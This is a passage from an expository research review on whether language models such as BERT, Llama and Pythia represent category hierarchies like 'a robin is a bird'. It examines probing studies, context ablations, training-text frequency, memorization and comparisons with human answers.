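The surrounding words provide much of the information. When Zhao and colleagues gave every word an arbitrary random vector and represented each sentence by the average of its words' vectors, the classifiers still reached an F-score of 0.63. Averaging fastText vectors instead gave 0.71. BERT scored higher than both, which shows that it combines a word with its context more usefully than averaging does.

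A few nearby words are usually enough to identify which sense of a word is meant. In "The Azande speak Zande", the last word names a language, although it can also name a people. The classifiers failed to identify the language when BERT was given only "Zande", but succeeded when it was also given two words on either side, including "speak". Overall, about five words of context on each side were useful to BERT, and a larger window added little.

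Zhao and colleagues also averaged BERT's vectors for a word over all its sentences, which leaves one fixed vector per word. The best of these averages scored about 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the sentence-specific vectors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that BERT's high performance may come mainly from learning good representations of words in general, rather than from adapting them to each sentence. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the two scores come from different tasks. Given the single vector for "Apple", the classifiers should answer yes to both "organization" and "food", but given a vector from a particular sentence, they have to choose the right one, which is harder. The small gap between the scores therefore doesn't measure how much the sentence contributes.

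A later study reports more mixed results with finer senses. In *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024) trained linear classifiers to identify a word's sense from BERT-base's vectors. In one dataset, the word always comes second in a short sentence, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", where "newspaper" means the company, not a copy of the paper. The classifiers worked well on these sentences, especially with vectors from BERT's middle and upper layers.

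In another dataset, the sentences were longer and the word could appear anywhere. Accuracy was similar in every layer, which the researchers attribute to the size of the dataset and to some senses being much more common than others. When they kept only one sentence per sense, the classifiers did very badly. The researchers conclude that BERT's success with short sentences doesn't extend systematically to other word positions and sentence lengths.

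The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the one-sentence dataset may have been impossible to learn from. The researchers trained on 80% of the sentences and tested on the rest. If each sense has only one sentence, a sense in the test set has no training examples, unless different words share sense labels. A classifier would then fail even if BERT separated the senses perfectly. The sentences also differ in length, position and subject matter, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

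### Removing the word or its context

Context can also have too much influence. Cao and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Marcos Garcia that used sentences such as "we're going to the airport by coach". Here "coach" means the same as "bus", so BERT's vector for "coach" should be closer to its vector for "bus" in the same sentence than to its vector for "bicycle". This was true in fewer than half of the cases for BERT, but in more than half for static embeddings. Garcia suggested that BERT may rely so heavily on the surrounding sentence that it gives similar vectors to different words in the same place.

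Cao and colleagues tested how much of the information about hypernymy comes from the word itself and how much from the sentence. They removed one or both of these sources from the models' vectors and trained new versions of their bilinear probe on what was left.

To remove the word, they replaced it with a mask in ModernBERT and LLaDA. For Llama, which reads only from left to right, they used the vector for the preceding word instead. To remove the context, they either let each word draw only on itself or made it draw equally on every word in the sentence.

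Together with the normal context, this gives three context conditions, each with and without the word. Cao and colleagues then calculated two averages from the probe's margins over its random control:

effect of removing the word = average of (margin without the word − margin with the word), over the three context conditions

effect of removing context = average of (margin with disrupted context − margin with normal context), over both kinds of disruption, with and without the word

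A more negative number means that the probe depended more on what they removed. These are the results for hypernymy, with the effect of removing the word before the slash and the effect of removing context after it:

| Measure | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability of direct pairs | −0.11 / −0.15 | −0.12 / −0.17 | −0.17 / −0.06 |
| Direction of direct pairs | −0.06 / −0.08 | −0.04 / −0.05 | −0.17 / −0.02 |
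| Transitivity (indirect pairs) | −0.10 / −0.06 | −0.11 / −0.02 | −0.24 / +0.07 |

For direct pairs such as "robin" and "bird", Llama depends more on the word, while ModernBERT and LLaDA depend somewhat more on the context. Some sentences in the body of the paper state the reverse, but these are probably mistakes, since the abstract, conclusion and figures all support the first reading.

For indirect pairs such as "robin" and "animal", all three models depend more on the word. Removing context even improves Llama's score. This makes sense if sentences about robins have little in common with sentences about animals in general, because the context then makes the two vectors less alike without helping the probe connect them.

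Cao and colleagues suggest that the models differ on direct pairs because of their training. A causal model has to predict the next word, so its vector for a word may carry more varied information. A simpler explanation is that Llama has less context to lose, because only the words before a noun can affect the noun's vector. Cutting off ModernBERT's sentences after the noun would show how much of the gap comes from this difference in context.

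The numbers also depend on whether each method removes only the information it is meant to remove. With "robin" masked, ModernBERT can still guess from "perches in its nest" that the missing word is a bird, so its vector may contain much of the information the mask was meant to hide. When the context is disrupted, some of the loss may come from general damage to the vectors as well as from the missing context, because the models never learned to handle such unusual contexts.

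ModernBERT's reliance on context has two possible explanations, with different implications for category knowledge. The sentence may help by showing which sense of an ambiguous noun is in use, or by describing what the noun refers to, as a mention of a nest does for a robin. Cao and colleagues used both ambiguous and unambiguous nouns, so comparing the two groups could help separate these explanations. An unambiguous noun has only one sense, so if removing the context lowered the probe's performance just as much for those nouns, the sentence would mainly be supplying a description.

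## Word frequency, training text and memorized pairs

BERT's training text mentions robins many times and probably includes sentences stating that a robin is a bird. According to the memorization hypothesis, BERT predicts "bird" because the two words appeared together in that text, or because the text contained sentences with the same pattern as the prompt, and not because BERT places robins in a hierarchy. Ravichander and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that BERT may act as "a sophisticated n-gram index", where an n-gram is a short run of words such as "robin is a".

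If they are right, BERT should do badly on rare nouns, because these seldom appear near a category word in its training text. It should also fail on pairs that never appear together in that text, however common each word is separately, and training on a pair in one wording should help it little with another. The fall in accuracy on plural prompts fits the last prediction. The success of "such as" prompts does too, since the training text must contain many phrases like "birds such as robins".

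The prediction about rare nouns is the least useful for deciding whether a model has memorized pairs or learned a hierarchy, because a few sentences may not be enough for even a model with a good hierarchy to learn where "imaret" belongs. Pairs absent from the training text are more informative, because a hierarchy should help with them and a list of stored pairs should not.

### Counts from Wikipedia

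Ravichander and colleagues looked for both effects in their 576 prompts. The nouns that BERT categorized correctly occur 5,098 times in Wikipedia on average, compared with 4,360 times for the nouns it got wrong. The difference was significant at the 5% level in a test that compares the order of the counts instead of their averages.

The averages differ by only 17%, which is small for word counts, since one noun can easily be a thousand times as common as another. A few words could also account for the difference. If BERT was right about 389 nouns, as in the closed-set singular test, three nouns with 100,000 occurrences each would add about 770 to their average, more than the whole gap. Medians would have been more informative.

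Their other analysis comes closer to the hypothesis. They searched Wikipedia for the pairs in the form "x is a y", and BERT was right about 78.34% of the pairs they found there, compared with 67.53% of all pairs. (They don't name the scoring method, but it was almost certainly closed-set. With open-vocabulary scoring BERT was right only 133 times in total, which would leave at most ten correct answers for all the pairs they didn't find.)

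The appendix doesn't give the number of attested pairs, but the percentage sets a minimum. No number below 157 can produce 78.34%, and with 157 pairs BERT was right about 123. It would then have been right about 266 of the remaining 419, or 63.5%. That is a gap of 15 points, too large to put down to chance. But more than two thirds of BERT's correct answers would then concern pairs that Wikipedia doesn't state in this form. (With more attested pairs, the gap would be wider and this share smaller.)

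Those 266 answers don't refute the hypothesis. The search misses sentences such as "the robin is a small brown bird" and "robins and other birds", and BERT could have learned the pair from either. BERT's training text also included thousands of books that the search didn't cover. Word2vec, which stores no sentences, also gets most of the 576 nouns right, so ordinary association could account for most of the 266.

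BERT might do better on attested pairs, meaning those stated in its training text, even if it had learned nothing from the sentences that state them. People are more likely to write "a trout is a fish" than "an imaret is a building", because trout are familiar and typical of their category. Familiar nouns also appear in many other sentences that give clues to their category, as "trout" does in sentences about rivers and fishing. A fairer comparison would match each attested pair with an unattested one from the same category whose noun is about as common. Training BERT again without the attesting sentences would settle the question.

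### Really rare nouns

The 576 nouns have average frequencies in the thousands, so they are a weak test of truly rare words. Schick and Schütze (2019) built a much larger test for this purpose in *Rare Words*. They sorted nouns by how often they occur in a copy of Wikipedia with just under a billion words. Of these nouns, 1,191 occur fewer than 10 times, 1,785 occur 10 to 99 times, and 4,750 occur 100 or more times.

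Schick and Schütze's answer key accepts WordNet hypernyms up to three links above either of a noun's two most frequent senses, but excludes very general words such as "object". They tried each noun in several wordings, including "is a" and "is a kind of", and counted only BERT's best result, because they wanted to test whether BERT understands the noun rather than a particular prompt.

The scores are mean reciprocal ranks on the 90% of the nouns that they kept for testing:

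| Model | Under 10 occurrences | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| BERT-large | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.462 |
| BERT-base with new noun vectors | 0.300 | 0.343 | 0.377 |
| BERT-large with new noun vectors | 0.299 | 0.323 | 0.401 |

BERT-base's score on common nouns is equivalent to always ranking its first correct answer between second and third place, and its score on rare nouns is equivalent to ranking it between third and fourth. The larger model is clearly better on common nouns but hardly better on rare ones. For "A lime is a", BERT's top three words are "lime", "lemon" and "fruit", and for "A kumquat is a" they are "noun", "horse" and "dog". BERT defaulted to these same answers in Ravichander and colleagues' sample of errors.

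BERT also processes rare words differently from common ones. For example, it splits "unicycle" into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle", which hides the useful parts "uni" and "cycle". To avoid this, Schick and Schütze trained a separate network to produce a single vector for a noun from its spelling and sentences containing it, then gave BERT this vector instead of the pieces. The last two rows of the table show the results. For "salsify", a root vegetable, BERT's answers changed from "cocktail", "toilet" and "noun" to "shrub", "flower" and "plant".

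The new vectors raise BERT-base's score on the rarest nouns by only 0.024, whereas the score for rare words tripled on a similar test of opposites. Splitting therefore explains part of BERT's trouble with rare nouns, but probably not most of it. BERT could also have improved on "salsify" without a hierarchy, because the sentences the network used may have included one that calls salsify a plant.

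The scores for rare nouns are well above zero, but generous scoring may account for much of that. BERT had several wordings of the prompt and about four acceptable answers for each noun. It could also copy part of a word, since "berry" is one of the correct answers for "lingonberry". A control that gave BERT the prompts with the noun hidden would show how much of its score comes from listing common categories.

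### Following BERT through its training

A trained model that predicts "fly" after "robins can" may have encountered this fact in its training text, or it may have inferred it from "birds can fly" and "robins are birds". A researcher can't tell which from the prediction alone, but during training they can give the model one of these premises and immediately check whether the conclusion has become more probable. Because "birds can fly" doesn't contain the word "robins", any specific effect on "robins can fly" must come through a connection between robins and birds that the model already has.

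Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022) used this method in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?* They trained a BERT-base model from scratch for a million steps and saved a copy every 50,000. At each of these points they put 20 premises into a batch of ordinary training text, let the model update its weights once, and measured the change:

effect of a premise = log P(conclusion, after the update) − log P(conclusion, before the update)

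They did this 200 times at each point, so each of their 711 examples appeared in about five different batches. Each example consists of three statements, such as "A boat has a hull", "A canoe has a hull" and "A canoe is a boat". Each statement also has a control word taken from a neighbouring category. For robins, the control for "bird" is "fish" and the control for "fly" is "swim". Any batch can shift BERT's predictions in general, so the premise has to raise the right word's probability more than the control word's to count as evidence of inference. If BERT were learning to infer, this advantage should grow as training goes on.

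By the end of training, premises like "birds can fly" raised the probability of the right word in "robins can ___" no more than that of the control word. Premises like "robins are birds" raised the control word's probability more than the right word's. Porada and colleagues point out that the control words start with lower probabilities, which may give them more room to rise, so they also compared changes in rank. Those changes showed no visible difference between the right words and the controls at any stage of training.

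Meanwhile, the gap between the right words and the controls widened during training, so BERT was learning the facts themselves. Porada and colleagues conclude that BERT learns such facts from words that occur together, not by inference.

Porada and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of inference, with one kind of question and a single update. A single update may be too little, since the changes in mean reciprocal rank were no larger than a few ten-thousandths. The premises were also ordinary facts, such as "birds can fly", which BERT probably already predicts quite well late in training. A sentence that a model predicts well changes its weights very little, so the growing familiarity of the premises could hide a growing ability to infer from them.

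BERT might also store the fact that robins are birds without using it to update its predictions about whether robins can fly. An experiment in the appendix gives some support for this. Porada and colleagues trained the saved copies of BERT further to classify statements as true or false. Given "birds can fly", the model had to classify "robins can fly" without being told that robins are birds. Copies from the very start of training scored 51%, those from step 50,000 scored 81%, and the final model scored 89%. So ordinary training gives BERT something that connects robins to birds, and BERT can learn to use it for inference. But this connection could still be only an association, because a model that labeled the statement true whenever "robin" and "bird" were closely related would get many of these items right.

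### Models with public training text

If a model's developers publish its training text, researchers can also search all of it. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) did this in *LECAT* for two families of causal language models, Pythia and OLMo 3. They studied 199 pairs that link a category to a feature, as in "airplanes are fast", rather than "is a" pairs.

They measured the probability the model gave each feature in five contexts. A model with flexible knowledge should rate "fast" highest for airplanes with strong engines, a little lower for plain "airplanes" and for red ones, lower still for airplanes with broken engines, and lowest for slow airplanes. For each pair, such as "airplane" and "fast", they counted how many neighbouring contexts the model ordered correctly and compared this count with the training text.

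One of the study's measures of the text was how much more often the category and the feature appear in the same document than chance would predict. This measure was unrelated to the scores of the smaller Pythia models. For the largest, the correlation was 0.13, which was statistically significant but accounts for less than 2% of the variation between pairs. Sentences that give a reason for the feature, such as one about cooks fetching charcoal to keep the ovens hot, had a slightly stronger correlation with the scores, at up to 0.21. Plain statements of the rule correlated negatively with the scores in every model, but never significantly. For example, "Hamsters are nocturnal" was among the pairs that models handled worst, although 40% of the excerpts about it state the rule outright.

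To test cause and effect, Mun and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories with added text about two invented categories, "valins", which are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. When the added text only repeated these rules, a context that should have strengthened the feature raised it above its level in the plain sentence just 3% of the time. The model's overall score was 0.47, compared with 0.51 when the added text mixed statements, examples, exceptions and contexts. This fits the idea that repetition leads to memorized sentences, but the difference is small and the test covered only two categories.

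One of their results fits generalization and memorization equally well. The test counts a pair as correct whenever "fast" is more probable for plain "airplanes" than for "red airplanes", by any amount. The largest Pythia models were correct on about 95% of pairs, but a model that had memorized "airplanes are fast" word for word and could not handle the added "red" would also pass easily. The small model trained only on repetitions passed 90% of the time.

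Other kinds of facts are much more strongly linked to the training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as a country and its currency in OLMo models. The more often the two names occurred together in training, the closer the model's encoding of the relation was to a simple linear one, with a correlation of 0.82. The frequency of either name alone correlated less strongly (0.66 and 0.59). A model has more ways to get a category right without having read the pair, because a category has many members that resemble one another, while a country's currency is a fact about one pair of names. This study would be worth repeating with "is a" pairs, which neither paper covers.

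### Generalizing from similar words

Suppose a model has never read that a bunting is a bird, but has read that sparrows are birds and that buntings sing, nest and migrate much as sparrows do. Its vectors for "bunting" and "sparrow" will be similar, so it may predict "bird" for both. It can make this prediction for "bunting" without having memorized the pair or stored a hierarchy of categories.

*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training on text can produce this kind of generalization. They invented eight things and a set of properties with made-up names, and arranged the things in a tree so that close neighbours shared more properties. They then continued training partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models on normal text, with a few sequences in each batch stating which thing has which property.

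The models also read that one thing had an extra property, but never read this about its closest neighbour. Sobotka and colleagues then measured how readily the model extended the property to that neighbour:

advantage = log P(the close neighbour's extra property) − average log P(extra properties of more distant things)

The property spread more readily within a category than across categories. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, which rules out a general tendency to give any invented property to any invented word. Clustering the models' vectors also recovered the whole tree, perfectly for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and almost perfectly for a small Pythia.

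This result seems to contradict Porada and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in important ways. Sobotka and colleagues repeated their facts over 5,000 updates instead of one, and used facts that the models couldn't have learned beforehand. Their models also generalized from one member of a category to another, whereas Porada and colleagues tested whether BERT could generalize from "birds" to "robins". The invented categories have no names, so the models never had to learn that one thing is a kind of another, and similarity between the members is enough to explain the result.

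Memorization and this kind of generalization seem to compete. Given the same training text, larger models learned the stated facts faster but showed a smaller advantage. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can store each fact separately, so it has less need to represent what the things have in common. The generalization also faded once training no longer included sentences about the invented things.

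Similarity can look very much like a hierarchy from outside. In the small tree of organisms that Nava and Wyart use to explain how co-occurrence alone can produce a hierarchical layout, the fitted strength of co-occurrence falls by about 70% with each additional link:

strength at distance d = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

This gives 0.57 for words one link apart, 0.17 for two links and 0.05 for three. They prove that word vectors built from such numbers have this layout. The numbers depend only on distance, so they are the same from "robin" to "bird" as from "bird" to "robin". Yet the strongest pattern in the vectors depends only on how high a word stands in the tree, so symmetric counts can still give a clue to which of two words is higher.

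Word frequency is another such clue. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* argues that models trained to judge inferences learn to favour conclusions that use more common words than the premise. This usually gives the right answer for inferences like "a robin, therefore a bird", but it makes the models less reliable when the conclusion contains the rarer word.

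Memory, similarity and a hierarchy make different predictions in cases that the usual tests don't include:

| Case | Stored pairs | Similar words | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bunting" and "bird", never read together | Wrong | Right, if buntings resemble known birds | Right, if it has placed buntings |
| "Penguin" and "bird", often read together | Right | Less certain than for "robin" | Right |
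| "Bat" and "bird", similar but a false pair | Rejected, if the words seldom occur together | Often accepted | Rejected |
| One new sentence, "A dax is a bird" | Stores that sentence | Little effect on other facts | "A dax is an animal" also becomes likely |

BERT's results with trained classifiers fit the middle column best, because the classifier did well on new nouns in familiar categories but poorly when the category was also new. But that experiment included no bats or penguins, so it can't show whether similarity causes BERT to make the errors this account predicts.

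Porada and colleagues came closest to testing the last row when they trained BERT on sentences like "robins are birds" and found no specific gain for "robins can fly". But BERT's earlier training text already included a lot about robins, so the sentence added little new information. Researchers could avoid this problem with an invented noun. They could add "A dax is a bird" to BERT's training text a few hundred times, with no other sentence about daxes, and then compare its scores for "A dax is an animal" and "A dax is a plant".

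## Larger models and comparison with people

Most of the evidence from prompts comes from BERT, which dates from 2018, or models of a similar size. Some later models have hundreds of times as many parameters, and many can answer a question in ordinary words. The earlier tests also included few people, so a low score could mean either that BERT lacked the knowledge or that the prompts were hard for anyone.

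In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) gave the same cloze prompts to 48 people and six models. The models were two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. The prompts covered hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy, antonymy and both directions of the part-whole relation.

### The same prompts for models and people

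In seven prompts, the missing word was a hypernym. Some used familiar phrasing, such as "A robin is a kind of a ___", while others described the words themselves, such as "The word robin has a more specific meaning than the word ___". In four others, it was a hyponym: "My favorite bird is a ___", "A bird, such as a ___", and two sentences saying that "bird" has a more general meaning (or sense) than the missing word. The blank always came last, as causal models require.

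The test used 687 nouns for hypernymy and 309 for hyponymy. The answer key includes words up to two links away from any WordNet sense of the noun, so "fruit" and "colour" can both be correct for "orange". On average, a noun has 8.9 acceptable hypernyms or 20.5 hyponyms.

Cao and colleagues ran each prompt with both "a" and "an" before the blank and combined the predictions, weighted by how common the two articles are in American English. This removes the clue that helped BERT with insects in the singular prompts. (They also report that Ravichander and colleagues always matched the article to the correct answer, so every insect prompt contained that clue.)

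Four people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, answered each prompt with up to five nouns per person. Cao and colleagues pooled the answers and ranked the words by frequency. The human score therefore reflects the answers of a small group, and the group's most common answer is probably more reliable than one person's first thought.

The researchers scored the ranked answers in five ways:

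| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Soundness | How often the top answer is in the key |
| Completeness | The share of the key that appears near the top of the list |
| Prototypicality | Half for the same top answer as people, half for a similar order |
| Symmetry (synonyms and antonyms only) | How often each word of a pair brings up the other |
| Distinguishability | How far words in the requested relation rank above words in a different one |

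Completeness puts people at a disadvantage because four people often list fewer words than the key contains, while a model ranks its whole vocabulary. Soundness is the easiest measure to compare with the earlier tests.

### Hypernyms and hyponyms

People scored 0.90 for soundness on antonyms and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the other five relations. The best models scored much lower on most of those five, at around 0.30. The human scores on the five are also well short of 1, which fits Shivagunde and colleagues' finding that people often complete a category sentence with a reasonable word that isn't in the answer key.

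The better Llama model beat the best masked model by 0.07 on hypernyms. On hyponyms, RoBERTa-large scored highest, at about 0.25. This was 0.10 above the better Llama model, though even the smaller Llama has more than twenty times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. All four masked models also beat both Llamas on completeness for hyponyms.

Cao and colleagues link this to the "reversal curse", the finding by Lukas Berglund and colleagues that causal models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In 2024, Viktor Moskvoretskii and colleagues also reported that language models named hypernyms better than hyponyms.

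The choice of prompts might explain much of the difference, however. These are the soundness scores for each model's best prompt:

| Model | Hypernyms | Hyponyms |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.22 ("is a subordinate type of") | 0.22 ("such as") |
| BERT-large | 0.34 ("is a subordinate type of") | 0.29 ("such as") |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.27 ("is a subordinate type of") | 0.24 ("such as") |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.47 ("is a type of") | 0.39 ("such as") |
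| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 ("is a") | 0.30 ("has a more general sense than") |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.46 ("is a kind of") | 0.31 ("has a more general meaning than") |

Llama's advantage on hypernyms disappears when each model is given its best prompt. On hyponyms, Llama 70B averaged about 0.15 over four prompts, but its best prompt reached 0.31. If the almost identical prompt with "sense" instead of "meaning" did about as well, the other two must have scored close to zero. One of those two was "such as", the best prompt for every masked model. Llama may do poorly on this prompt because it continues "A bird, such as a" with an adjective, rather than because it has a general difficulty going from "bird" to "robin".

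Model size made little difference within the Llama family. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.01 lower than the 8-billion one on hypernyms and 0.02 higher on hyponyms. RoBERTa-large scored 0.12 higher than RoBERTa-base on hypernyms and 0.11 higher on hyponyms, although it is less than three times as large.

Models also score lower than people partly because they received less instruction. The researchers told people to answer with nouns and to avoid phrases, but gave the models only an unfinished sentence. A model that continues "A robin is a" with "small" scores zero, even if "bird" would have come next. The prompts also had no full stop after the blank, and Lialin and colleagues found that BERT does much worse without one. Even with the best prompts, though, the highest model score for hypernyms is 0.47, which is below the lowest human average for any relation, 0.54.

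### Telling the relations apart

Distinguishability is the measure most relevant to direction. For a prompt that asks for relation r, the score compares the positions of its words with those of another relation, s:

score = average relative rank of s-words − average relative rank of r-words

A rank near zero puts a word near the top of the list, so a high score means that the requested words come first. Cao and colleagues set negative scores to zero. The causal models scored below 0.20 on telling hyponyms from hypernyms, so they often ranked words from the wrong direction almost as high as words from the right one. The probes in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* recovered direction much better from Llama 3.1 8B's vectors, but a model does not necessarily use that information when it predicts a word.

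Cao and colleagues also combined the scores for all 30 ordered pairs of relations by measuring the area under a curve, which equals the sum of the 30 scores. People reached 21.3, Llama 70B 12.3 and BERT-base 7.5. The researchers read these totals as the average number of pairs that people or a model can distinguish, but a total of 12.3 could come from a perfect score on about 12 pairs or a score of 0.41 on all 30.

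People made mistakes too, and tended to mix up synonyms with hypernyms and hyponyms. This fits an older experiment in which people sorting word pairs put synonyms and category pairs close together. Similarly, when crowd workers rated word pairs for hypernymy, they gave synonyms about the same score as hypernym pairs one or two levels apart.

### How consistent people are

The experiment suggests how wording affects people. Their two most common hypernyms for "orange" were "fruit" and "colour", which tied with some prompts, while "fruit" came first with others. People all gave the same word in only 55 of 4,809 hypernym cases, and in 399 cases every answer was equally common. A model that answers "fruit" to one wording and "colour" to another is therefore behaving much as people do. "Cars are trees" is a different kind of error, because no sense of "car" makes it true.

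Cao and colleagues also tested whether the spread of scores differed between prompts. It did for all six models, on the soundness of both hypernyms and hyponyms, but they found insufficient evidence of this for people.

This sounds like good evidence that people are more consistent, but the test is less sensitive for people than for models. Each top answer is either right or wrong, so the variance depends only on the share of right answers, p:

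variance = p(1 − p)

If a change of wording raises a model's score from 0.1 to 0.3, the variance more than doubles, from 0.09 to 0.21. If it raises people's score by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.7, the variance falls only from 0.25 to 0.21. People could therefore be as sensitive to wording as the models and still show little difference in spread. Paired accuracy for individual people would be a better standard, but the pooled results don't include it.

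### Completing a sentence and judging a statement

Newer models can also answer a direct question such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (*RankAlign*, 2025) compared answers to such questions with completions of "A poodle is a kind of ___". They mainly used Gemma-2-2B, a causal model with 2 billion parameters. The test contained equal numbers of true and false word pairs, and the false pairs varied in how similar the two words were.

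For each pair, they calculated how strongly the model favoured the category in each format:

completion score = log [ P(category) / (1 − P(category)) ]

question score = log [ P(yes) / P(no) ]

The question score separated true pairs from false ones with an AUC of 0.97, so even this small model does very well when given both words. The two scores correlated at 0.76 over all pairs, but only at 0.55 among the true pairs. With other wordings, the correlation among true pairs fell as low as 0.22.

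A low correlation isn't always a sign of inconsistency. For the poodle, Gemma gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" as an answer to the question, but gave "mammal" a relatively low probability as a completion. A person might also answer "yes" but finish the sentence with "dog", which is more natural, although "mammal" is also true. The olive example is more troubling, because "fruit" was Gemma's most probable completion for "Olives are a kind of", yet it answered "no" to "Do you think olives are fruit?" Even here, a person might hesitate, since olives are fruit to a botanist but not to most cooks.

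Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the model to rank its "yes" answers in the same order as its completions. The correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94, and the method worked almost as well on words that weren't in the training pairs. But the judgements didn't become more accurate, and their AUC fell slightly, to 0.935. One likely reason is that the training lowers the model's confidence in true but unusual completions, such as "mammal" for "poodle".

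### The bias towards "yes"

Yes-or-no questions introduce another problem, because a model can answer correctly by agreeing with everything. The form of the question can encourage this. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that a question beginning "Is it not probable that" can sound as if it expects "yes". A test therefore needs questions whose correct answer is "no", and the choice of those questions matters:

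| Way of answering | Is a robin a bird? | Is a robin a vehicle? | Is a bird a robin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Always "no" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "Yes" if the words are associated | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Using a hierarchy | Right | Right | Right |

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) used the first two kinds of question in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They tested seven pairs of models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Each pair was a text-only model and a version of it trained further on images. Most of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning they were also trained to follow requests.

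One of Qin and colleagues' tests has 276 hypernym pairs. A model gets credit for "cat" and "animal" only if it answers "yes" to "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" and "no" to the same question about four wrong categories, such as "vehicle" and "fruit". Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, and giving the same answer to every question would score zero. They report that most of the models did well.

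That is a much more encouraging result than BERT's on plural prompts, but it doesn't test direction, because association alone is enough to pass.

*The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) tests the part-whole relation by reversing questions. A model that correctly answers "yes" to "Is the wheel a part of the car?" is then asked "Is the car a part of the wheel?" The same design would suit hypernymy, with "Is every bird a robin?" as the reversed question.

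### Chains of categories

A model may correctly answer that a dog is a mammal but fail to use this fact elsewhere. To test this, Qin and colleagues wrote descriptions of scenes and asked about the things in them. For a scene with a dog, for example, they ask whether it contains any dogs, canines, mammals, vertebrates or animals. Each question again comes with four versions about something that isn't in the scene.

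They scored the answers in three ways. Overall accuracy counts every group of five questions separately. Conditional accuracy counts only the more general categories, and only where the model was right about the dog itself. Hierarchical consistency requires the model to be right at every level. A model that was right about everything except vertebrates would have a conditional accuracy of 75% for this chain but a hierarchical consistency of zero.

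In six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images did better, even though the test contained only text. On the direct questions, the two models in most pairs scored about the same. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images changes how well a model uses its category knowledge, but not the knowledge itself. Results on direct questions may therefore overstate how well a model can use its category knowledge. But the models in a pair sometimes differed in other ways. For example, Molmo is instruction-tuned, unlike the text-only Qwen2 in its pair.

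The scene test is also better at detecting a model that always answers "yes" than one that always answers "no". In some groups, all five correct answers are "no", as when the question is whether there are white dogs and the only dog is brown. These groups make up 40% of the test, so a model that always answered "no" would have an overall accuracy of 40%.

Other chains combine a category with a property. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes the question-answering model Macaw answering "yes" to whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but "no" to whether a sparrow has feet. This example comes from a 2022 paper and may not hold for current models.

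In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) tried to help models with a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A dog jumping with a ball in its mouth" implies "An animal with a ball", but not "A cat with a ball". They used ConceptNet to look up relations between the words and sorted these into compatible and incompatible. A relation is compatible if the second word is more general than the first or means the same, and incompatible if it is more specific or names something different. They put these relations into the prompts and combined the models' answers into a single decision.

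Accuracy rose by about 10% for some models, with the clearest gains on sentences that don't follow. This suggests that the models weren't fully using category relations on their own. However, the gain doesn't show whether they lacked the facts or had them and failed to apply them, because the prompts both supplied the facts and drew attention to them.

The direction rule also has exceptions. "There is a dog" implies "There is an animal", but "There is no dog" doesn't imply "There is no animal". A model that has learned only that a specific word can always be replaced with a more general one would get the second case wrong.

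### Reasoning in text before answering

Cao, Rodriguez, Qin and their colleagues all scored a model's immediate answer, either the next word or the choice between "yes" and "no". Many current models can write out several steps before answering. If someone asks whether a robin is an animal, such a model might write that a robin is a bird and birds are animals, then answer "yes".

The model would then give transitive answers even if it had stored only the pairs robin-bird and bird-animal, because the written steps connect them. It could similarly restate a plural question in the singular, or answer "no" to "Is every bird a robin?" by giving a sparrow as a counterexample.

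For someone who only wants reliable answers, it doesn't matter whether the consistency comes from written steps or from the model's vectors. Consistency from written steps also goes beyond a list of stored answers, since the same steps work for new combinations. But it isn't evidence that the model's vectors encode a hierarchy, and it may disappear when the model has to answer without writing the steps first.

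However, a model that reasons in writing still has to keep word senses apart. If it confuses the two senses of "orange", it could conclude that a blood orange is a colour.

Researchers could measure how much the written steps contribute by asking the same questions with and without them. If paired accuracy were high only with the steps, the consistency would come mainly from explicit reasoning. If it were high in both conditions, the consistency would have to come from something else, such as a hierarchy or a very large store of facts.

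As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested the newest frontier models on reversed, reworded and chained category questions. The closest recent evidence concerns other subjects. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions, with settings that removed random variation from the answers. Models answered up to 23% of questions correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, and gave conflicting answers to up to 47% of the sets of rewordings. These maximums don't show how often a typical model changes its answer, but they do show that models newer than BERT can still be sensitive to wording.

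Size may matter more for consistency on such questions than it did for Llama's category completions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent across rewordings (a correlation of 0.79). Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (−0.51). All the models that Qin and colleagues tested are in the smaller group, so their results on categories may not hold for larger models.
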